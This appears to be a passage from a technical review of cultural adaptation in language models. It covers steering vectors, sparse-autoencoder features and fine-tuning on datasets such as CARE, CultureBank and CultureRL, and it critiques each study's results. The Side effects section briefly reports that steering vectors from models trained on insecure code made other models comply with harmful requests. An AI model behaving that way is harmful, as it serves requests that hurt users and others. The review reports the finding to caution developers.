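Veselovsky and colleagues measured the gap between naming the country and only implying it through the language used. The gap reached 68 percentage points for the multilingual model Aya 8B in Bengali. They then tested in Gemma 2 9B whether a steering vector could replace a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

The researchers used activation patching to find the right layers. They ran the model on a question that included the cultural context, copied the last token's activations at one layer, and pasted them into a run on the same question without the context. If the answer changed from the American option to the local one, that layer carried the relevant information. One version of the question labelled the options with letters and the other with numbers, so that the pasted activations could not just carry over the label of the right answer.

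Applying steering vectors at these layers made answers more local without the sentence. A vector built from questions about likely names also worked on questions about cities, and vectors transferred between languages. In open-ended writing, steered stories were as varied as those written without the sentence, and a model judge rated the steered stories more faithful to the culture.

Veselovsky and colleagues also found preliminary evidence for a universal vector, which steers the model towards the culture associated with the prompt's language. Such a vector could help someone who writes in Bengali for Bengali readers, but not the employee in the running example.

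### Splitting activations into readable features

A vector made by subtraction is hard to interpret, because it mixes together every respect in which the two sets of texts differ. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that helps to untangle activations. It approximates them as a sum of features:

h ≈ Σ z(j) · d(j), with the sum running over all features j.

Each feature has a fixed direction *d(j)*, and *z(j)* measures how active the feature is at a given token. There are many more features than numbers in *h*, often tens of thousands per layer. The network learns to reconstruct *h* accurately while keeping nearly all the *z(j)* at zero. Each feature therefore tends to respond to something specific, and researchers can label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. The labels are approximate, since a feature may respond to several unrelated things.

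In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu found features that respond selectively to particular cultures and stay stable when the wording or task type changes.

### Cultural embeddings

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University used such features for steering in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They took 100 statements about each of 22 countries from CANDLE, a collection of cultural facts from the web, and had GPT-4.1 write another 100 per country about less familiar customs. After another model checked these for accuracy, 4,334 statements remained.

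The generated statements could not mention the country, its cities or its people, whereas every CANDLE statement names its country. With CANDLE alone, 14% of the features selected in Gemma 2 2B came from the first layer, which mostly registers individual words. With the generated statements included, the share fell to 0.2%.

For each statement, the researchers recorded the highest activity of every feature across the tokens. They then ranked the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activity *a* reveals about the country *c*:

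I = Σ p(a, c) · log[ p(a, c) / (p(a) · p(c)) ]

The highest-ranked features make up the "cultural embedding". A country's profile *p* is the average activity of these features over its statements. To steer towards a country, the researchers subtract the average profile of all the other countries and convert the result back into activations:

δ = p(target) − average of p(others)

v = Σ δ(j) · d(j)

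The method adds α*v* to the activations at every layer where memory allows. The paper illustrates the profiles with an invented example of three countries, and the last row here applies the steering formula to that example.

| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Direction δ for Japan | 4.67 | −2.17 | −0.83 |

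(A fourth feature, for breakfast, is equally active for all three countries, so it reveals nothing and drops out.)

Steering towards Japan thus promotes rice but suppresses tea, because tea is part of the Japanese profile but a larger part of the British one. The method pushes towards what distinguishes a country from the others, which is not the same as what is typical there. With 22 countries, each comparison country matters less, but the formula still favours distinctive traits, which could produce caricatures.

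The real features include one for olives and olive oil, which Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share. Russia's most distinctive features concern sanctions and international relations, probably because much of the text about Russia covers these topics. Most of the other country-specific features the paper describes concern food, places, institutions or national identity, and none concerns manners.

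### Defaults and gains

The researchers tested three small models on the 24 open-ended prompts from Veselovsky and colleagues, such as "Write me a short story about a boy and his kite". They first compared Gemma 2 9B's answers with the country profiles. When the prompt named no country, 33% of its answers were closest to the American profile and 27% to the British one.

This fits the other evidence of an Anglophone default, but the method assigns every answer to one of the 22 countries, even answers with no cultural content, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. Steering spread the answers much more evenly across countries, but part of that effect is built into the method, because the steering vectors come from the same profiles used to measure the result.

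The main test compared steering against the prompt "I am from X". Two model judges rated how faithfully each text represented the culture and how rare its cultural details were, and disagreements between them counted as ties. With Gemma 2 9B, steering without naming the country won 48% of comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%. On rarity, it won 53% and lost 17%. Steering combined with the prompt beat the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

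The results varied by country. Steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness for Thailand and lost 3. For the United States, it won 10 and lost 6, with many ties. For three countries, it did as well as the prompt or worse.

| Country | Steering alone against the prompt (wins–ties–losses) | Steering with the prompt against the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 5–9–11 | 13–7–5 |
| Israel | 5–10–10 | 9–10–6 |
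| Russia | 10–5–10 | 11–6–8 |

The researchers suggest that these vectors carry relevant knowledge but do not identify the country clearly enough, so the model also needs the country's name. The feature lists give some support to this explanation for Egypt, whose main features in the first and later layers concern Islam and Arabic culture and also appear among Turkey's. But with 25 comparisons per country, 5 wins against 11 losses could easily be due to chance.

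### How fair was the comparison?

The baseline prompt, "I am from X", was weak. It describes the user without asking for a local story, and it was the least effective of the three wordings that Wedgwood and colleagues tested on survey questions. A prompt that asks for uncommon local details would have been a fairer baseline, especially on rarity.

The choice of steering strength also favoured steering. For each country, the researchers tried four values of α and took the smallest one at which steering without the country's name scored higher on culture than the prompt did, provided that fluency was at least 5 out of 10. The paper describes no separate prompts for this choice, so the researchers apparently used the test prompts. If steering were no better than the prompt, and the four scores were independent, at least one would still beat the prompt's score 94% of the time. The 48% win rate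 is therefore probably too high. The 55% for steering combined with the prompt is less directly affected, because the rule did not use that combination's scores.

Fluency served only as a filter, so a text could become much less fluent and still win. The judges' idea of faithfulness is also questionable. When asked to review an imaginary gadget for India, the model given a prompt naming the country described a device that brews chai, which scored 7 for faithfulness. Steering combined with the prompt produced a divine flute "From the house of Lord Krishna", which scored 8. For Egypt, the same combination produced a story about a boy named Ka-Ra whose kite bore hieroglyphs and the god Horus, which scored 6. The prompt alone produced a story in which Youssef flies a red and gold kite from his grandfather. It scored 5, though an Egyptian reader might well prefer it.

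A custom that the model made up could also pass for rare insider knowledge under the rarity score. Still, steering changed the content a great deal without adding any text to the prompt. A single vector per layer cannot store hundreds of separate facts, so most of the genuine local details must already have been in the model. For these countries at least, the model already had some of the cultural knowledge that its replies lacked without steering.

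### Steering values in concrete dilemmas

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered values instead of local content. They turned the ten WVS questions behind the cultural map into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The score is the probability the model gives to each option.

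To build the vectors for each of the map's two axes, they recorded activations for a situation followed by one option, such as the secular choice, and subtracted those for the same situation followed by the opposite option. The vectors therefore contain no information about any country, and the target country determines only how strongly to steer. They chose this strength on part of the training scenarios and tested it on 300 others, which is a cleaner procedure than the one in the study of cultural embeddings.

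The table shows distances from human positions on the map, averaged over Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The persona prompt described a typical resident's answers to the ten questions.

| Model | No adaptation | Detailed persona prompt | Persona prompt with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.19 | 1.99 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.15 | 2.04 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.11 | 2.70 | 0.50 |

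Adding steering to the persona prompt brought Qwen close to the survey results for all four countries but changed Llama's results little. The combination was significantly closer to the survey results than the unadapted model in every case except Gemma on Denmark. Gemma did worse with steering than with the persona prompt alone for Denmark (1.63 against 1.19) and Vietnam (1.67 against 1.18). The search for the best steering strength included zero, so the chosen strengths must have helped on the training scenarios but not on new ones.

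The two axes were hard to control separately. For each unit that steering alone moved a model along the intended axis, it also moved the model 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. The axes are also correlated across countries (r = 0.47), so the models may have learned a real pattern. But the overlap makes it difficult to match a country that departs from that pattern, such as one with secular values and a strong concern for economic security.

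These distances also compare different kinds of responses, the models' choices in dilemmas and people's survey answers. To check whether the two are related, Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese people both the survey questions and the dilemmas. Survey answers predicted choices in the matching dilemmas for six of the ten topics, but for one of those six, trust, the relationship was negative. A model could therefore match Vietnam's survey position exactly and still choose differently from Vietnamese people in the dilemmas.

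### Why vectors fail on some texts

A steering vector that works on average can still have no effect on particular texts, or the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2025) investigated why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences in activations between paired texts pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two sides of the pairs were well separated along the steering vector.

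In the two-dimensional example, the differences (−1, 3) and (0, 2) point in nearly the same direction, so their average suits both requests. Suppose a third request, for a thank-you note, gave a difference of (3, −2). The average of all three would be (0.67, 1), which is at right angles to the third difference. Adding this average to the activations for the thank-you note would not move them in the direction that the sentence about the Japanese manager does.

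Culture seems especially prone to this problem because a single country label covers food, forms of address, law and religion, which may each require a different change. A developer can measure how well the differences agree before using a vector and, if agreement is low, could build separate vectors for, say, etiquette and local references. Dao-Sy and colleagues likewise suspect that steering brought little improvement on their moral dilemmas because one fixed vector per country fit six separate preferences poorly.

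Steering toward a language as a proxy for its culture has not worked well either. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) describes using language vectors to improve answers to questions about local culture. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5 percentage points for individual places and fell in other setups.

### Steering an answer or a letter

Multiple-choice tests can also make steering look more successful than it is. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether behaviour in a given setting is taboo, normal or expected, with the options labelled A, B and C in that order. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. A vector that represents the idea "expected" should favour that option under any letter, while one that represents the letter C should keep favouring C.

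The table shows averages for three pairs of judgements and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each figure is a change in log probability, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
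| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

In all five reassignments, the vectors' effect depended more on the answer letter than on its meaning, and in two of them the vectors pushed the models away from the intended judgement. But on another set of questions about social norms, the meaning had the larger effect, so the problem depends on the task.

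The cultural studies above are less exposed to this problem. Dang and colleagues built their vectors from the text of the options and assigned the letters at random in the test, so a preference for one letter should largely cancel out. The study of cultural embeddings used free text without lettered options. But a developer who sees a steered model do better on a cultural quiz should at least shuffle the options before trusting the result. Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores and written answers can lead to different conclusions about the same vector, so even a valid gain on a quiz may not carry over to written text such as an e-mail.

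### Side effects

Strong steering can degrade the text, and even moderate steering can affect unrelated abilities. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, steering alone lowered accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of knowledge, from 60.8% to 56.4% for Gemma, from 58.5% to 56.1% for Llama and from 73.4% to 70.7% for Qwen. The detailed persona prompt lowered Gemma's accuracy about as much, to 56.2%, but did not lower Llama's.

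Some side effects are more serious. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) took vectors from models they had trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, and found that these vectors also led other models to comply with harmful requests in unrelated areas. Nothing suggests that a vector for Japanese culture would do this, but a developer cannot assume that a vector affects only what its name describes. Tests of a cultural vector should therefore include requests unrelated to culture.

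Better ways of building and applying vectors may reduce these problems. *YaPO* (2026) learns the strengths of sparse autoencoder features by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. Across fifteen cultural contexts, this narrowed the gap between prompts that name the culture and prompts that do not. Training was also more stable than for ordinary vectors.

Steering can also be limited to the tokens that need it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a classifier to find tokens whose activations fell short of a desired trait, such as honesty, and steered only those. This preserved the model's general abilities better than steering every token. For culture, the classifier would have to identify which parts of a text need adapting, such as the greeting in the message to the manager but not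 the date of the dinner.

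## Fine-tuning on culturally annotated data

A program has to add a steering vector every time the model runs, and a single vector cannot hold many facts. Fine-tuning makes a lasting change and can teach a model things it did not know, but suitable data is hard to get.

### What annotators supply

Culturally annotated data come in several forms. The table shows what each might look like for the refusal to Kenji Tanaka, the department head.

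| Annotation | Example | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Example reply | A refusal in Japanese that begins "Tanaka-buchō" | SFT |
| Ratings, or a choice between replies | That refusal gets 9 out of 10, and "Hi Kenji" gets 3 | DPO |
| Description of a norm | "Address a manager by family name and job title" | SFT, or a standard for scoring replies |
| Survey answer | "Work should always come first": agree | SFT on questions and answers |

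These annotations may come from paid native speakers, survey respondents or social media users. Often, another language model writes or judges the examples instead.

### How SFT and DPO use the data

SFT raises the probability of each token in an example reply *y* to a request *x*. It does so by lowering the loss

L = −Σ log p(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1)), with the sum running over the tokens t of the reply.

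If the model has written "Tanaka-" and gives "buchō" a probability of 5%, this token adds 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds 0.69. SFT shows the model a good reply but not what to avoid, and it gives the tokens in the job title the same weight as those in the date of the dinner.

DPO learns from a chosen reply *c* and a rejected reply *r* to the same request. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the original, π₀:

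L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r)) ] ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Suppose annotators prefer a refusal that begins "Tanaka-buchō" and mentions a prior commitment over one that begins "Hi Kenji" and mentions basketball tickets. Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the logarithm for the chosen reply has risen to 2, making that reply 7.4 times as likely as before. The logarithm for the rejected reply has fallen to −1, making it about a third as likely. With β = 0.1, the difference between the logarithms, scaled by β, is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss falls to about 0.554.

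The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If the chosen reply had fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 4, the loss would also be 0.554, although the model would be less likely to write the good refusal. A single pair also doesn't show whether the annotators objected to the first name, the tickets or the tone, and separating these takes many varied pairs.

### CARE: replies rated by native speakers

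For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, along with about 31,700 replies judged by native speakers. Of the questions, 2,245 concern Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture, and the rest concern other cultures. Most of the questions came from existing datasets, but these contained little about social norms and everyday life, so native speakers wrote roughly 650 others, partly inspired by social-media posts about culture shock. One question is how to address one's boss politely in China, and the reference answer is to use a title with the family name, such as "Manager Wang".

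Nine models answered each question. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators then ranked the replies and rated them from 1 to 10. The Chinese and Arab annotators were students at universities abroad, and the Japanese ones were graduates who had lived abroad. Nine other native speakers each rated replies to 75 questions and agreed closely with the original annotators (Krippendorff's alpha 0.84–0.92).

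The researchers paired the highest-rated and lowest-rated replies to each question and trained four models on these pairs with DPO. They held back 150 questions per language for testing. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 10 against reference answers, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings.

| Model | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 → 5.85 | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
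| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.62 → 5.06 | 7.29 → 7.61 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 → 3.87 | 3.78 → 4.89 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 → 2.39 | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve scores rose. The table only partly supports Guo and colleagues' conclusion that models with more cultural knowledge at the start benefit more. Mistral fits this pattern because it started lowest and gained least, but Llama started third in every language and gained the most points in each. A model may need some knowledge before DPO can help, but above that level, higher starting scores did not bring bigger gains. The stronger models also had less room to improve.

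The gains were smallest on the 30 questions about Japanese social norms, where they would matter most for the message to Tanaka. The four models improved by only 0.03 to 0.33 points on these questions. Further training on large amounts of Japanese text and instructions did far more for Japanese. The Swallow models are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral that other developers trained this way. The Swallow version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.69 on the Japanese test, against 2.63 for the original, and DPO on CARE then raised this to 6.01. Much of what the original Llama lacked was therefore Japanese language or knowledge, which a few hundred preference pairs cannot supply.

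Using a larger model also achieves more than fine-tuning a small one. Without any cultural training, GPT-4o scored between 8.1 and 8.7 in the three languages, though it was also the judge. DeepSeek V3 scored between 8.0 and 9.2. Both models date from 2024.

### Is it the culture in the data that helps?

DPO on any preference data might improve a model's answers, so Guo and colleagues also trained the models on general preference data that favor truthful, honest and helpful replies. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and language, models trained on CARE did better than those trained on any of the general datasets. In the other two, Llama in Arabic and Mistral in Chinese, they fell short by small margins.

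The researchers emphasise that CARE won with 3 to 17 times less data, which is true against the largest Arabic and Japanese datasets. In Chinese, however, CARE's training set had 1,513 questions and the general ones had between 1,100 and 2,000 pairs. Two of the three general datasets were also machine-translated from English, with preferences that did not come from people, so CARE may have won partly because its language or preference judgements were better. The third, HelpSteer3, contains human preferences about untranslated replies. CARE beat it in seven of eight comparisons, but HelpSteer3 was smaller, with only about 200 pairs in Japanese.

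SFT on CARE's human-written reference answers worked much worse than DPO. It lowered seven of the twelve scores, including Qwen's in Chinese, which fell from 7.29 to 5.40. One possible reason is that many reference answers are a sentence or two long, and a model that imitates them will lose points with a judge that rewards depth. If so, the models may have lost less cultural knowledge than the scores suggest.

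Annotators were told to score replies on accuracy, relevance and detail, and to rely on the reference answer. A reply with wrong information had to score below 6, and more useful details meant a higher score. The replies chosen for DPO therefore explain a culture well, but are not necessarily written in a manner that suits its members. Some questions are also closer to a quiz than to daily life. Native speakers said they knew the answer to 87% of the questions about Japanese norms, but only 17% of those about specific Japanese people, places and things.

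Fine-tuning on CARE did little harm to the general abilities of Llama 3.1 8B, the only model that Guo and colleagues tested for this. Its accuracy on the English version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 0.1 points of 69.1%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on the Arabic and Chinese versions and rose from 28.8% to 30.2% on the Japanese one. Guo and colleagues ran no separate mathematics benchmark and did not measure the variety of the model's writing.

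### Preference pairs without human preferences

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, used preference data for a narrower purpose, to stop small models from producing replies that insult cultures. Their questions cover eleven cultures and invite prejudice, for example by asking how Arab xenophobia prevents Arabs from embracing new technologies. A language model wrote the questions from topics in the WVS, and the training set contains more than 18,000.

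Models made the choices between replies, although the paper describes the data as feedback from diverse annotators. In one type of pair, the rejected reply came from Mistral 7B, which the researchers had told to answer harmfully, and the preferred reply came from one of two Llama models, picked at random. In the other type, GPT-4 chose between two harmless replies. Students from varied backgrounds checked the test questions, though.

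The researchers compared DPO with ORPO, which combines SFT on the preferred reply with a penalty that lowers the odds of the rejected one. On questions specific to one culture, the share of harmful replies from Mistral 7B fell from 72% to 39% with DPO and to 2% with ORPO. (The paper's headline figure, a fall from 71.96% to 3.07%, compares results from two different test sets.) For Phi, a model with four billion parameters, the share rose from 36% to 56% with DPO and fell to 2% with ORPO. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The choice of training method can therefore matter more than the data. However, a model that never insults Arabs may still write badly for Arab readers.

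### CultureBank: norms from social media

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to collect norms at scale in *CultureBank*. They gathered English comments from TikTok posts tagged with phrases such as "culture shock", and had language models extract and group the cultural claims. Each entry records who does what, in which setting, and what share of the comments agree. The process produced about 12,000 entries from TikTok and, when applied to Reddit, another 11,000. People who checked 200 of the TikTok entries considered 84.5% of them meaningful.

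The researchers trained Mixtral, an open model, on 9,402 of the TikTok entries with SFT, then used DPO on about 2,000 it had struggled with. They tested it with questions from imaginary clients, such as a traveller who wants to know how to say thank you in Japan. GPT-4 scored how fully each answer expressed the relevant entry, for instance that people in Japan do not tip. The average score rose from 66.9 to 67.5 after SFT and 68.7 after DPO. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and found the final model more culturally aware than the original in 36% of cases and equally aware in 49%.

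The gain came from less common claims. For entries based on more than 50 comments, the score fell slightly, from 73.9 to 72.4. This fits the idea that training helps most with knowledge the model lacks, although only 70 test entries had that many comments.

### What survey answers alone teach

Survey answers are an attractive source of training data because they already exist for many countries. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how useful these answers are by training a separate adapter for each of ten cultures, defined by language and country, such as Arabic in Iraq and Jordan. The training data were WVS questions with the typical answers, plus reworded versions.

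The adapted models then labelled 68,607 online texts in ten languages, mostly for whether they were offensive. This tests whether learning a population's stated values changes how a model handles a practical task. The score is F1, which combines the share of offensive texts a model finds with the share of its "offensive" labels that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

Training on survey data helped only the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score rose from 23.8 to 27.2. This gain may have had little to do with culture, because the base model often gave no usable answer and training on multiple-choice questions reduced such failures from 20% to 15%. The instruction-tuned version's failures fell from 21% to 11%, but its score did not improve, which suggests that its valid answers became less accurate.

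If the adapters had learned something specific to each culture, each should have done best on texts from its own culture. For the instruction-tuned Llama, this was true of only two of the ten cultures. The adapter trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico did best on its own texts and on those in seven other languages, including Arabic, Bengali and German. Mexican opinions about work and family seem unlikely to help a model recognise insults in Bengali.

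### What stories and encyclopedia articles add

Adilazuarda and colleagues then added Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, the collection of questions about acceptable behaviour on which DISCA was tested. Each NormAd entry contains background on a country's etiquette, a rule, a short story and an explanation of whether the character behaved acceptably. The table shows average F1 scores on the online texts for three instruction-tuned models.

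| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| Survey answers | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| NormAd | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 31.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Survey answers and NormAd | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

NormAd helped Llama a lot. But for Gemma and Qwen, no combination of data did better than no training at all.

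The researchers' main argument for stories is that they keep the cultures more distinct. For each culture, they divided the score of the matching adapter by the best score that any adapter achieved on the same texts, then averaged the ten results:

C-DIST = (1/n) Σ M(i,i) / max M(j,i), with the maximum taken over all adapters j.

Here M(j,i) is the score of the adapter for culture *j* on texts from culture *i*. A C-DIST of 1 means that no adapter beats the matching one. Adding NormAd to the survey answers raised C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama, from 0.81 to 0.83 for Gemma and from 0.92 to 0.94 for Qwen. It was the only combination that improved all three models.

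However, C-DIST would also be 1 if all ten adapters behaved identically, because every ratio would be 1. Part of Llama's improvement came from its adapters becoming more alike. On the same relative scale, the average score of the adapters for the wrong culture also rose, from 0.72 to 0.80. The matching adapter now scored highest for only one of the ten cultures, Spanish. So NormAd made Llama better at the task, and the matching adapters gained somewhat more than the others, but the adapters did not become specialists in their own cultures.

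### Interference with factual knowledge

Training a model on opinions should not change what it knows about chemistry, so Adilazuarda and colleagues tested the adapters on MMLU. With training on survey answers alone, the instruction-tuned Llama's average fell from 45.4 to 42.8, though they describe this in the text as an improvement. The base model's average fell from 35.1 to 33.6, but its adapters ranged from 19.7 for Turkish to 48.7 for Bengali.

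Other training data had much larger effects. The table shows average MMLU scores for the instruction-tuned models.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 42.8 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia | 26.3 | 8.2 | 58.3 |
| NormAd | 19.6 | 8.1 | 65.6 |
| Survey answers and NormAd | 50.4 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
| All three | 52.6 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

MMLU scores collapsed after training on NormAd alone mostly because the models failed to answer in the required form, rather than because they lost knowledge. After this training, 72% of Llama's answers and 83% of Gemma's were invalid, compared with 10% of Qwen's. Adding the survey questions, which are multiple-choice like MMLU, eliminated the invalid answers.

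The highest scores need a similar explanation. Llama's score rose from 45.4 to 52.6 after training on all three sources, although none of them teaches the sciences that MMLU covers. Guo and colleagues measured 69.1% for the unadapted model on the same benchmark, so the original score was probably low because of how the test presented the questions or read the answers. Training may have just made the model better at taking this version of the test. Cultural training can change MMLU scores a great deal, but these results don't show how much knowledge the models gained or lost.

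### Role-played conversations

Several researchers have tried to create better cultural data without new annotators. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, start from the idea that people learn a culture by watching and imitating others and understanding their intentions. In their method, CLCA, Llama 3.1 70B plays two characters with private goals in a culturally adapted scene. A conversation in a London bar might move to a teahouse in Suzhou. GPT-4 discards poor conversations, and a model labels the intention behind each turn, such as showing humility towards someone of higher status. A smaller model then learns to continue the conversations and name the intentions.

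The researchers tested CLCA on 44 WVS questions for five countries, with personas based on real respondents. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the distribution of a model's answers was from that of people's answers, where 0 means no difference. The divergence fell from 0.601 to 0.511 for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest improvement among seven models, but rose slightly for Qwen2.5 7B.

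Training Llama on conversations about mathematics, to test whether the social content mattered, lowered the divergence to 0.582, close to the 0.570 from cultural conversations without intention labels. The labels alone had no effect. Only cultural conversations with intention labels produced the large gain, so the conversations seem to help mainly when the model also learns what the speakers intend.

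### Answers that change under a cultural prompt

CultureSPA, a method from Xu, Leng and colleagues, uses a model's own answers as training data. Llama 3 8B writes about 13,000 questions in the style of the World Values Survey. It answers each one with no culture named and as a person from each of 18 countries. If naming a country changes the answer, the new answer becomes a training example for that country. This produces about 62,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

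During testing, the prompt still names the country, so the training strengthens the model's response to a cultural prompt. This resembles amplifying the prompt's effect on the logits, but the change is stored in the weights and adds no computation when the model generates replies. The average score rose only slightly, from 66.2 with the prompt alone to 67.3, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with each country's most common survey answers. The MMLU score stayed the same, while accuracy on school mathematics fell from 79.3% to 77.9%.

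The choice of training examples mattered. When Xu and colleagues trained on answers that stayed the same under the cultural prompt, the model moved closer to countries it already matched well, such as Canada and Britain, and further from countries in Asia and Africa. They argue that unchanged answers tend to reflect the model's default bias. But a changed answer may be a stereotype, and the method cannot distinguish stereotypes from real cultural differences.

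### A reward based on norms

CLCA and CultureSPA both train models to imitate examples. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had a model write its own replies and rewarded those that express a country's norms. They selected 62 WVS questions whose most common answer differs between countries and turned each country's answer into a statement, such as "I agree that work should always come first". They then grouped the questions into eight themes.

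For each training question, the program finds the closest theme, and the model writes several replies. GPT-4o-mini compares each reply with the country's statements on that theme. A reply scores +1 if it supports at least one statement, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. The training method, group relative policy optimization, then compares each reply's reward *r* with the others in its group:

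advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four replies receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −1, their advantages are 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training makes the first two replies more likely and the last much less likely, without anyone having to write a reference answer. The third reply, which is evasive, also becomes less likely despite its neutral reward, because the others scored higher on average.

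Zhao and colleagues trained a separate Qwen2.5 3B model for each of nine countries, using 500 questions per country. They scored how closely the distribution of the model's answers matched that of people's answers in the World Values Survey (WVS), with 100 meaning an exact match. The average score rose from 72.5 to 79.5, compared with 75.9 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Iraq improved most, from 70.8 to 86.4, while SFT reached only 75.0.

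### What a new culture costs

The sources differ in whose judgement the model learns and how much human work a new culture requires.

| Source | Whose judgement the model learns | Human work for a new culture |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | A few native speakers with experience abroad | Writing questions and reference answers, and rating nine replies per question |
| Cultural-harm pairs | Llama models and GPT-4 | Mainly checking the test questions |
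| CultureBank | English-speaking users of social media | Checking samples |
| Survey answers with NormAd | Survey respondents and the compilers of NormAd | A national survey and descriptions of norms, if none exist |
| CLCA | Llama 3.1 70B, filtered by GPT-4 | Almost none |
| CultureSPA | The model itself | Almost none |
| CultureRL | Survey majorities, as interpreted by GPT-4o-mini | A national survey, if none exists |

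CARE's ratings were not very expensive. The Arabic part contains 862 questions with nine replies each, or about 7,800 ratings. If each rating took a minute, the work would cost about $2,300 at the $18 an hour that Guo and colleagues paid, and the Chinese part, which is twice as large, would cost about $4,600. Writing the questions and reference answers would add to the cost, but a company that serves a whole country could easily afford the total. A small community may have more trouble finding qualified annotators.

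Developers can also combine data from several cultures. Guo and colleagues compared equal numbers of preference pairs and found that Llama did best on Chinese and Arab culture when half the pairs concerned other cultures. CultureSPA scored 67.3 with one model for all 18 countries and 66.8 with separate models. With one model for all nine countries, CultureRL's average on the WVS rose from 79.5 to 82.8. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained a single Llama adapter on the survey answers of all ten cultures, it scored 34.6 on the online texts, against 28.0 for separate adapters. Except in Guo and colleagues' comparison, the joint models were also trained on more data in total, which may explain part of their advantage. Even so, a developer who adds a culture can probably build on data from other cultures.

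### Whose judgement?

A small group of annotators can reflect only a narrow range of a culture's views. Two students at an American university cannot represent Arab countries from Morocco to Iraq. The close agreement among CARE's annotators is only partly reassuring, because they rated replies against a reference answer and the researchers had left out highly controversial topics, on which opinions would have diverged.

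Surveys include far more people, but the training data often keep only the most common answer. CultureRL then penalises replies that contradict that answer, so an Iraqi who disagrees with the majority would get a model trained to argue against them. CultureBank at least records how many comments agree with each claim. But people who post in English about culture shock are often visitors or migrants, who notice what surprises them and may overlook what locals take for granted.

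When a model supplies the judgement, the training data can contain only what that model has already learned. For CultureSPA this is deliberate, since it aims to bring out unused knowledge. Its gain suggests that Llama 3 8B had some unused knowledge, but the gain is small, which suggests that the prompt had already brought out most of it. CLCA can transfer knowledge from a large model to a small one, along with any caricatures. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that the conversations could contain stereotypes and unrealistic behaviour. Filtering the conversations with GPT-4 helps only where its judgements are more accurate than those of the model that wrote them.

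### Circular tests

Some tests also resemble the training data too closely. CultureRL takes its norms from the WVS, and its main test uses WVS questions. A high score therefore shows that the reward worked, but is weaker evidence that the model understands the country. CLCA's role-play instructions described each country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, so the conversations may contain some information about that country's WVS answers. This is less of a problem for CultureSPA. Its questions imitate the WVS, but its training answers come only from the model, so the gain cannot come from memorising people's responses.

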